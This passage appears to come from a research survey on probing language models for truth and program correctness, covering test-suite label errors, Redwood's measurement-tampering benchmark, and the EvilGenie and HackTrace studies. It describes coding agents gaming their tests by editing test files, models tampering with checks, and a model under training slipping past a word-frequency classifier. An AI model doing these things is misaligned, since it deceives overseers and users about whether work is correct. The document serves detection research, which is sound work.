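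A low disagreement rate also makes the overall error rate misleading. Suppose the candidates disagree on 5% of a dataset's statements and 1% of all labels are wrong. If every wrong label falls on a statement where the candidates disagree, perhaps because those statements have unusual types or formats, then 20% of the labels on those statements are wrong. Using twenty of those labels still leads to the wrong choice only about 0.3% of the time. But if 3% of all labels are wrong and they all fall on those statements, 60% of the labels there are wrong, and collecting more of them makes a wrong choice more likely.

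### When every error points the same way

Test results produce an extreme version of this problem when the candidates are "this patch is correct" and "this patch passes this suite", and the labels come from running the suite. The two candidates disagree only on false passes, which the run labels "true", and false fails, which it labels "false". The label matches "passes this suite" in both cases, so as a label for correctness it is wrong on every disagreement, and the bound no longer applies.

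Take 1,000 patches, of which 500 pass, and suppose that 10% of the passing patches are wrong, the lower end of what the audits of SWE-bench suggest. Assume for simplicity that there are no false fails. The labels then match the two candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Matches on the 950 other patches | Matches on the 50 false passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This patch is correct" | 950 | 0 | 950 |
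| "This patch passes this suite" | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the errors had instead been random, with 10% of labels wrong on 50 disagreements, "this patch is correct" would have matched about 45 of them. Here it matches none, and a single false pass is enough to put the wrong candidate ahead. A sample of n passing patches contains at least one false pass with probability 1 − 0.9^n:

| Passing patches in the sample | Chance that the labels favour "passes this suite" |
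|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

In the remaining cases, the two candidates tie. "This patch is correct" never wins in any sample, and a larger sample makes the researcher more likely to choose the wrong candidate.

Stronger tests only partly solve this problem. If the researcher relabels the patches with a better suite that catches more than half of the 50 false passes, "this patch is correct" will fit the labels better than "passes the original suite". But "passes the new suite" will fit them better still, if the model represents something close to that. Each improvement to the tests brings the labels closer to correctness, and only a suite without mistakes would make them match it exactly.

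In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a related trade-off by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on mixes of accurate labels, which cost one unit each, and labels from a much smaller model, which cost a tenth of a unit. With a budget of 65 units, the best mix contained only cheap labels and gave 70% accuracy. With 4,097 units, the best mix contained only accurate labels and gave 87%. Once there were enough cheap labels for training to level off, it was better to spend the rest of the budget on accurate ones. These experiments fine-tuned the model itself, so they provide little evidence about how many labels a probe would need, but the cheap labels' errors presumably had the same kind of pattern as a weak test suite's.

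### Labelling the statement that the run settles

When an incorrect patch passes its tests, the passing label is wrong only if the researcher attaches it to the statement "this patch is correct". If the statement is "this patch passes its tests", the label is accurate, and the feature "this is true" matches it.

Besides truth, the model may represent the narrower property "this patch passes its tests", which also fits these labels. Negated statements help distinguish the two. When a patch passes, "this patch fails at least one test" is false, but a feature that detects passing patches still scores it highly. Statements about outputs and halting also help, because a feature about test suites doesn't indicate whether "f(7) returns 16" is true. Few features other than truth fit all the labels when the researcher mixes statements about tests, outputs and halting with their negations.

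Researchers can choose a feature using statements they can check by running code, but they usually want to know whether a patch fixes the issue as described, which running the code cannot establish. The feature must therefore carry over to statements that execution cannot check, and the labels alone do not guarantee that it will.

In particular, execution labels cannot distinguish a feature for "this is true" from one for "what an engineer who ran the code would report", however many programs the researcher runs. The engineer would report the same output, halt or test result that the sandbox recorded, so the two features agree on every statement that a run settles, and m stays at zero. They can differ on a patch whose flaw no run has exposed, but there the researcher has no execution label to choose between them.

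### Probes trained where the model is truthful

Researchers have tested whether a probe carries over by deliberately training models to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 52.

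Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts, the correct answer is also what the model will output, so the labels cannot show which of the two a probe has learned to detect. Which one it learns depends on how the model represents them and on how the researcher trains the probe. Prompts with Bob show which one the probe learned, because there the model outputs something false.

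The best method was logistic regression on the activations of contrast pairs. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap it recovered between a floor, the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and a ceiling, the AUROC of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. A probe trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probe was trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is 75% of the gap.

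The arithmetic datasets have the labels most like execution labels, since a computer can check every answer. In the harder test, the same method recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication, 81% for addition, 75% for squaring, 73% for modular addition and 49% for subtraction. Transfer was substantial but uneven, even between tasks as similar as addition and subtraction.

Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. This rule uses labels only from the training prompts, so a researcher could use it with execution labels.

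They also found that probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts still tracked his answers in Alice's prompts. The models seem to have represented both points of view at once, whichever one they were about to express. This is an example of several candidate features in one model, and it shows that a probe trained on the wrong labels can generalise as consistently as one trained on the right ones.

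Methods without labels did worse. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's, even though a method that needs no labels should in principle benefit from the extra data. Its one advantage was that CCS probes that did well on the training prompts nearly always did well on Bob's too, while the performance of supervised probes on Bob's prompts was harder to predict.

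These models are an easier case than a researcher might face, because their mistakes follow simple rules that a single name triggers and the fine-tuning changed the models only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%. The results also depend on the assumption that the model uses a truthful process wherever labels exist. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always use some other process that differs from the truth only on questions that nobody can check. Their datasets do not test that possibility, and execution labels would not reveal it.

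### From simple statements to longer computations

Probes transfer less well when the new statements need more steps of computation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements of controlled difficulty. Some were equations with one, two or three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Others were claims about cities, ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to how many cities in a list are in a given country. The wrong equations were off by at most ten, so a probe could not succeed by spotting absurd numbers.

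On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation ones. A probe trained on statements counting two cities scored 0.57 on statements counting five, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was available and the transferred probe missed it. On three-operation equations, even a probe trained on the same task often scored low. With one of the prompts it scored 0.59, probably because the model had not computed the result while reading the equation.

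Transfer from calculation to fact was much better. A probe trained on single-operation equations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple statements about cities. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, this rose to 1.0, and probes trained on two-operation equations reached 0.96. This is encouraging for execution labels, because a probe trained on labels anyone can compute also worked on facts outside mathematics. The facts were easy, though, so the test cannot distinguish a probe for "this is true" from a probe for "a person would say this is true".

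The choice of layer also mattered. Probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", giving an AUROC near zero. In middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation correctly. Testing only plain statements would not have revealed this difference, which is another reason to include negations among the labelled statements.

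Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and probed only the last token. They note that harder statements are longer, so length may explain part of the drop. A larger model may carry out more steps while reading a statement, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

Other features can block transfer even between statements of similar difficulty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed to generalise to those five types. Probes trained on another kind of lie, where the expectation of honesty is inverted, scored about 0.28, well below guessing. In base models, which have not been trained further as chat assistants, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types. Assistant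 training may therefore change how many candidate features a researcher has to distinguish.

### Stress tests against a ceiling with true labels

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested how probes and related methods fail. It compared methods that use no labels with "easy-to-hard" methods, which use labels only for a simpler task. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements that one number is larger than another, which a computer can label. The ceiling for comparison was a probe trained on the target task's true labels, which a user would not have in practice.

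Their first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

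They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's scores matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. A researcher who looked only at how confidently such a probe separated the statements could not tell that it had found the wrong feature.

One of the remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was close to the choice described in this section. They scored 128 or 256 candidate directions on the number comparisons and gave more weight to those that did well, so that a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. Combinations of directions found with PCA were the only methods that avoided the political feature. On online comments, however, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, they still mostly followed toxicity. Number comparisons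 can only count against a candidate that gets them wrong, and it is hard to predict which rival features will.

The second challenge was unbalanced training data. The task was to rank safe sequences of command-line instructions above malicious ones, after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. The 70B result suggests that a probe trained on computed labels can transfer to judgements about intent. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so the probe might have gained from recognising that model's style.

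For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no definite truth value, and hoped the opinions would get middling scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method was much more confident about them than about the opinions. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that one method treated every politically liberal answer as correct. The ceiling probe behaved as intended, but it had been trained with a target of 0.5 for the opinions.

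The patches that SWE-bench auditors could not decide about pose the same problem. Statements about outputs are all true or false, so a probe trained only on them sees no undecided cases. Programs with random outputs could supply some. For example, the statement "`f(random.randint(1, 30))` returns at most 10" is true in half of all runs. A researcher could give it a target of 0.5, then check whether the probe also gives intermediate scores to the undecided patches.

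## Can a probe tell a correct program from one that only passes its tests?

More labels from the same test suite cannot separate "this program is correct" from "this program passes the suite", so a researcher who wants to probe for correctness needs another method. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built a benchmark of four datasets for trying out possible methods. They focused on measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with several checks at once so that a bad outcome looks good. A program that passes its tests without doing its job also makes a bad outcome look good, and one of the four datasets consists of short programs and their test results.

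### How the benchmark works

Each item has a text, several yes/no measurements, and a hidden yes/no fact that the measurements are supposed to indicate. An item whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the fact is true and a fake positive if it is false. The trusted set contains only easy items, and their measurements always agree with the fact. The untrusted set also contains fake positives, such as false passes.

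A method may use the texts, the measurements and each item's set, but not the true labels of untrusted items. Those labels serve only to score the methods and to train a probe whose performance is treated as a ceiling. The split represents the case where a developer first trains a model to copy human work, which people understand, and then rewards it for good test results. After the second stage, people may no longer be able to follow what the model does.

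The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. Both items in each comparison passed every check, so a probe that detects only "all checks pass" scores about 0.5. A method gets no credit for spotting programs that fail a test, since running the tests already identifies them.

### Programs and their test results

The function-correctness dataset has about 280,000 items. Each contains a problem description, 5 to 10 test cases and a Python function, and the measurements are the results of running the tests. About 50,000 items come from the benchmarks APPS and MBPP. Even a model with 16 billion parameters struggled to predict test results when trained only on these human-written problems, so the other 230,000 items come from 38,215 easier problems that a language model wrote.

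The correct functions are the benchmarks' own solutions or, for the AI-written problems, solutions by GPT-4. Roger and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's solutions are wrong less than 5% of the time. To get incorrect functions, they had a model write code meant to fail in some cases, for example by mishandling an edge case.

The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer. Some functions of that length do pass tests while being wrong, like the `add` function that doubles its first argument, so the researchers removed every short function that was incorrect but passed at least one test. The training set has 113,560 items:

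| Set | Kind of function | Share of training items |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Correct | 8% |
| Trusted | Fails every test | 2% |
| Untrusted | Correct | 36% |
| Untrusted | Incorrect but passes every test | 4.5% |
| Untrusted | Passes some tests and fails others | 40.5% |
| Untrusted | Fails every test | 9% |

In the evaluation set of 11,706 items, 40% are false passes, which makes the score more precise.

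Roger and colleagues included the test cases in the model's input to make the test results easier to predict, a setup they call very unrealistic. Even with the test cases, CodeGen 2B, a code model with 2 billion parameters, predicted the results poorly after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.77 for single tests and 0.80 for whether all tests passed. An appendix gives 0.82 and 0.73 instead, which is no better overall.

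### A diamond in a vault

In another dataset, running the program can settle the hidden fact itself. Each item is a Python program with a list called a vault, which starts with a Diamond object in it. The hidden fact is whether a Diamond object is still in the list after a "protector" and a "robber" have each run some code. Three checks then report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's text description mentions a diamond. All three can be positive when the diamond is gone, because the code can leave a substitute that satisfies one of the checks or change what a check reports.

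Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy and 76 hard templates. Programs from the easy templates never produce a positive check without a diamond, so they make up the trusted set. Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs: 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative checks and 15% have mixed results. Eight versions of the dataset each leave out a random quarter of the hard actions. CodeGen 350M, a much smaller model than the one used for function correctness, predicted single checks with an AUROC of 0.97.

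The remaining two datasets get their labels from GPT-4, not from running code. One contains stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditor, and the other contains texts edited according to a list of conditions.

### Searching without true labels

All the probing techniques start from the same fine-tuned model, which Roger and colleagues train to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive. If the model has to work out the underlying fact to predict several measurements, its activations may contain that fact. They will certainly contain a direction for "all measurements are positive", because the model is trained to predict this.

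One simple baseline fine-tunes the whole model on only the trusted set. The other uses the prediction model's estimated probability that all checks will pass, which would help if that probability were lower for fake positives than for real ones.

The most direct technique is to freeze the prediction model and train a new linear probe on the trusted set. The labels in that set fit "the fact is true" and "all checks pass" equally well, so the probe may rediscover the direction that the fine-tuning created. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a complete spurious correlation and proposes learning a set of concepts instead of a single one.

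The second technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses disagreements between the measurements. For example, if two cameras film a room and someone tampers with only one, the recordings will contradict each other. Roger and colleagues train a probe to separate trusted items from untrusted items whose measurements disagree, leaving out all other untrusted items. They hope that signs of partial tampering also appear when the tampering succeeds completely. A related technique trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake positives among the untrusted ones look less like the trusted ones.

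Probing after concept erasure removes the "all checks pass" direction before training the probe. Write z for an item's activations, and let d be the average of z over untrusted items that pass every check minus its average over untrusted items that fail at least one. The method replaces z with

z′ = z − (z·d / d·d) d

and trains a probe on the trusted set using z′. An invented example with two numbers shows how this can work. The first number is 1 if all tests pass and the second is 1 if the program is correct. Among the untrusted programs that pass, four in five are correct, so their average is (1, 0.8). If the failing programs are all at (0, 0), d is also (1, 0.8).

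| Program | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Incorrect, passes | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| Incorrect, fails | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

On the trusted set, the probe learns to separate the first row from the third. The resulting direction gives correct programs a small positive score, failing programs a score of zero, and false passes a negative score, even though the probe never trained on a false pass.

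This technique works poorly when there are few false passes, because d then points almost equally along both numbers, and removing it also removes most of the difference in correctness. In the example, if one in five passing programs is a false pass, the distance between correct and failing programs shrinks from 1.41 to 0.16. If four in five are, it shrinks only to 0.78. On the diamond data, the technique beat the others only when fake positives were numerous relative to real ones.

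The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the whole model further. The model still learns to predict each separate check on every item, but it no longer learns to predict "all checks pass" on untrusted items where every check passed. On the remaining items, the underlying fact alone is enough to predict "all checks pass", so the model may stop using signs of tampering for that prediction. Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains the method's success on the diamond data. Leaving out the training on separate checks gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full method.

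### Results on the four datasets

The table shows how well each model predicted the measurements, and how well the techniques then separated real from fake positives:

| Dataset and model | AUROC, single measurement | AUROC, all positive | Separating real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, CodeGen 350M | 0.97 | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the baselines, and the best reached 0.93 |
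| Stories, Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering was best, but far from perfect |
| Text edits, MPT 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines, but not by enough to match the ceiling |
| Function correctness, CodeGen 2B | 0.77 | 0.80 | The simple baselines beat the probes and exclusion fine-tuning |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond dataset. The main text puts all the techniques well below the probe trained on true labels, but a summary table shows four of them coming close. The scores changed little when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, so the model was probably not relying on what it had learned about code before fine-tuning. The techniques also worked about as well on kinds of action not seen in training.

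On the stories, some baselines and the trusted-set probe had problems that more data of the same kind would not fix. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so what they learned from easy stories led them to rank fake positives above real ones. The probe for evidence of tampering failed in a variant where each story stated whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent. Roger and colleagues suggest that it had learned "the auditor would find evidence of tampering" instead of "there is tampering". Both are true in cases of partial tampering, so the probe's training data could not separate them.

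Roger and colleagues think every technique scored low on function correctness mainly because the model predicted both the test results and the true labels badly. They were still surprised that the simple baselines did best.

The dataset also lacks the clues that some techniques need. In the diamond programs, mixed results are strong evidence that something has interfered with a check. Here, a function that passes six of its eight tests usually has a bug, so a probe trained on such functions learns about ordinary bugs. The model may also predict each test without determining whether the whole function is correct, for instance by checking for errors only in the lines that the test runs. If so, training it to predict test results does not push it to represent correctness.

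The team's own summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes probing for evidence of tampering as probably useful in practice but not robust. A later reviewer, commenting on that post, regretted that hardly anyone had used the benchmark and argued that for most important tasks nobody can build several checks robust enough for this approach. Code is an unusually favourable case because tests are easy to add, though tests written by the same person or model can miss the same errors.

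### Catching code that games its tests

The wrong functions in Redwood's dataset came from a model that was told to write them. More recent work studies coding agents that take shortcuts to pass their tests, for example by changing the tests or fitting the code to the known examples. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting these shortcuts without activations, on programming problems from LiveCodeBench: running additional hidden tests, having a language model judge the code, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

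Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used activations in *HackTrace*. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had up to three turns per attempt to write code and see the test results, and it could edit the visible tests in only one of two settings. The prompts encouraged it to pass by any means. Another 12 test cases per problem stayed hidden.

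The labels came only partly from running code. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 attempts using the final files, the changes to the tests, and the results of the visible and hidden tests. The remaining attempts had failed the visible tests without changing them, so the researchers labelled them honest by rule. A second model agreed with the judge about shortcuts in 95.9% of 107,035 earlier attempts. A person helped by a language model agreed with 97.0% of the labels in a sample of 305.

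Their probes read the activations that Qwen3-8B produced while writing its final turn. The best of these, called MultiMax, gives every token a score based on two layers and averages the eight highest. The researchers compared it with a "self-report" probe, an approach from earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The self-report probe shows the model its finished code, asks whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the activations at that point. It therefore resembles one half of a contrast pair, but the researchers trained it on the shortcut labels. The test problems were all new, and the scores are within-problem AUROCs:

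| Method | Model could edit the tests | Model could not edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Asking Qwen3-8B directly | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Probes on the writing activations plus file features | 0.996 | 0.999 |

These scores are far above those of ordinary correctness probes, but the task is easier. In the first setting, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved changes to the tests, so simply comparing files finds most of them. The 22 file features score almost as well as the probes in both settings. The activations clearly contain information about shortcuts, but a probe could be detecting what the code looks like.

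The more informative figure is MultiMax's 0.993 on attempts that passed tests the model could not edit, because passing those tests does not distinguish shortcuts from honest work. This setup resembles Redwood's comparison of real and fake positives, but the classes here depend on how the model tried to pass, regardless of whether its program is correct. Honest programs count as negatives even if they have undetected bugs. The positives include 150 attempts in which the model took a shortcut but the program still passed the hidden tests.

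Jiang and colleagues also tried a second kind of label, which is positive only if a shortcut worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained on these labels recognised successful shortcuts well, with AUROCs between about 0.74 and 0.99. But their AUROCs for detecting all shortcut attempts, successful or not, were only 0.13 to 0.65. Many were far below 0.5 because failed attempts were labelled negative, which taught the detectors to score them low. The test data also contained only 333 successful shortcuts, 80% of them from three problems. Where the model could not edit the tests, the choice of label mattered much less.

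To check whether the probes had only learned to recognise the prompt, the researchers removed the encouragement and collected new attempts. When the tests were read-only, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 of 4,000. The unchanged probes caught 70% to 87% of these 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts, at a threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the original test data. When the tests were editable, removing the encouragement did not reduce the shortcuts, and the probes' within-problem AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1.00.

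Other studies have used labels with a more obvious confound. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Wilhelm and colleagues that labelled each program by whether a hacking model or a control model had written it. A probe can predict these labels by recognising which model wrote the program, regardless of what the program does.

### Training against the probe

A probe that catches shortcuts in a fixed dataset may stop working once a model is trained against it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to pass visible tests, with and without a penalty based on a probe's score. Without the penalty, shortcuts made up 82% to 91% of the passing attempts on held-out problems. With a strong penalty, they made up 1% to 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. A weak penalty did not work reliably, because a detected shortcut could still receive more reward than an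 honest failure.

Penalizing the model during training with a classifier based only on word frequencies failed. By step 240, the classifier's AUROC on the model's own passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, because the model wrote shortcuts with few comments. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. The longest runs had only 360 steps and the researchers didn't deliberately attack the probe, so longer training or a deliberate attack might still evade it.

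Many false passes remained after shortcuts were removed. Under the strong penalties, honest passes made up 27% to 32% of attempts, but honest programs that also passed the hidden tests made up only 16% to 17%. Roughly four in ten honest passes were therefore wrong. The probe was not trained to detect them, because its labels do not distinguish honest mistakes from correct solutions.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong labels?

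The failure on Redwood's function-correctness dataset may mean that CodeGen 2B did not represent whether a function was correct, or that it did but the trusted set and the test results were not enough to identify the representation.

There is strong evidence that the model lacked the knowledge the probes were looking for. It often could not tell whether a particular test would pass, even when given the input and the expected result, and knowing that a function works on every valid input is usually harder. The probe trained on true labels also did poorly in absolute terms, and we shouldn't expect techniques without those labels to do better. If missing knowledge is the whole explanation, the experiment is weak evidence about the techniques, and a stronger model might reverse the result.

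However, the paper also reports that the probe trained on true labels did much better than the simple baselines, so the activations held some useful information that the other techniques did not find. That information may not have been about correctness. The correct functions came from the benchmarks or from GPT-4's attempts to solve the problem, while the incorrect ones came from a model trying to write flawed code. The probe could have improved its score by recognising the difference in style.

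The stories are a clearer case of the second explanation. The probe trained on true labels was almost perfect on them, so the model held the information in a form a linear probe could use, but no technique without those labels came close. Better knowledge in the model is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

Missing knowledge is the more likely main cause for CodeGen 2B. It is a less convincing explanation for current models, which predict the outputs of short functions far better, at least when they can reason first. The ordinary correctness probes on gpt-oss-20b also suggest that newer models represent something about whether a particular program works. But those probes separated passing programs from failing ones, and separating correct programs from false passes may be harder.

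Current tools allow an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could use functions with few enough possible inputs to test every input, which gives true labels, and a deliberately weak test suite as the measurements. The same model should write both the correct and the incorrect functions while honestly trying to solve the problem, so that style does not reveal the label. The researcher would then train one probe on the true labels and others with Redwood's techniques, and compare only functions that pass the weak suite and answer the same problem. If the first probe also scores about 0.5, the model has no linear representation of correctness for a probe to find. If it scores 0.9 and the others stay near 0.5, the model represents correctness and the weak labels are the obstacle.
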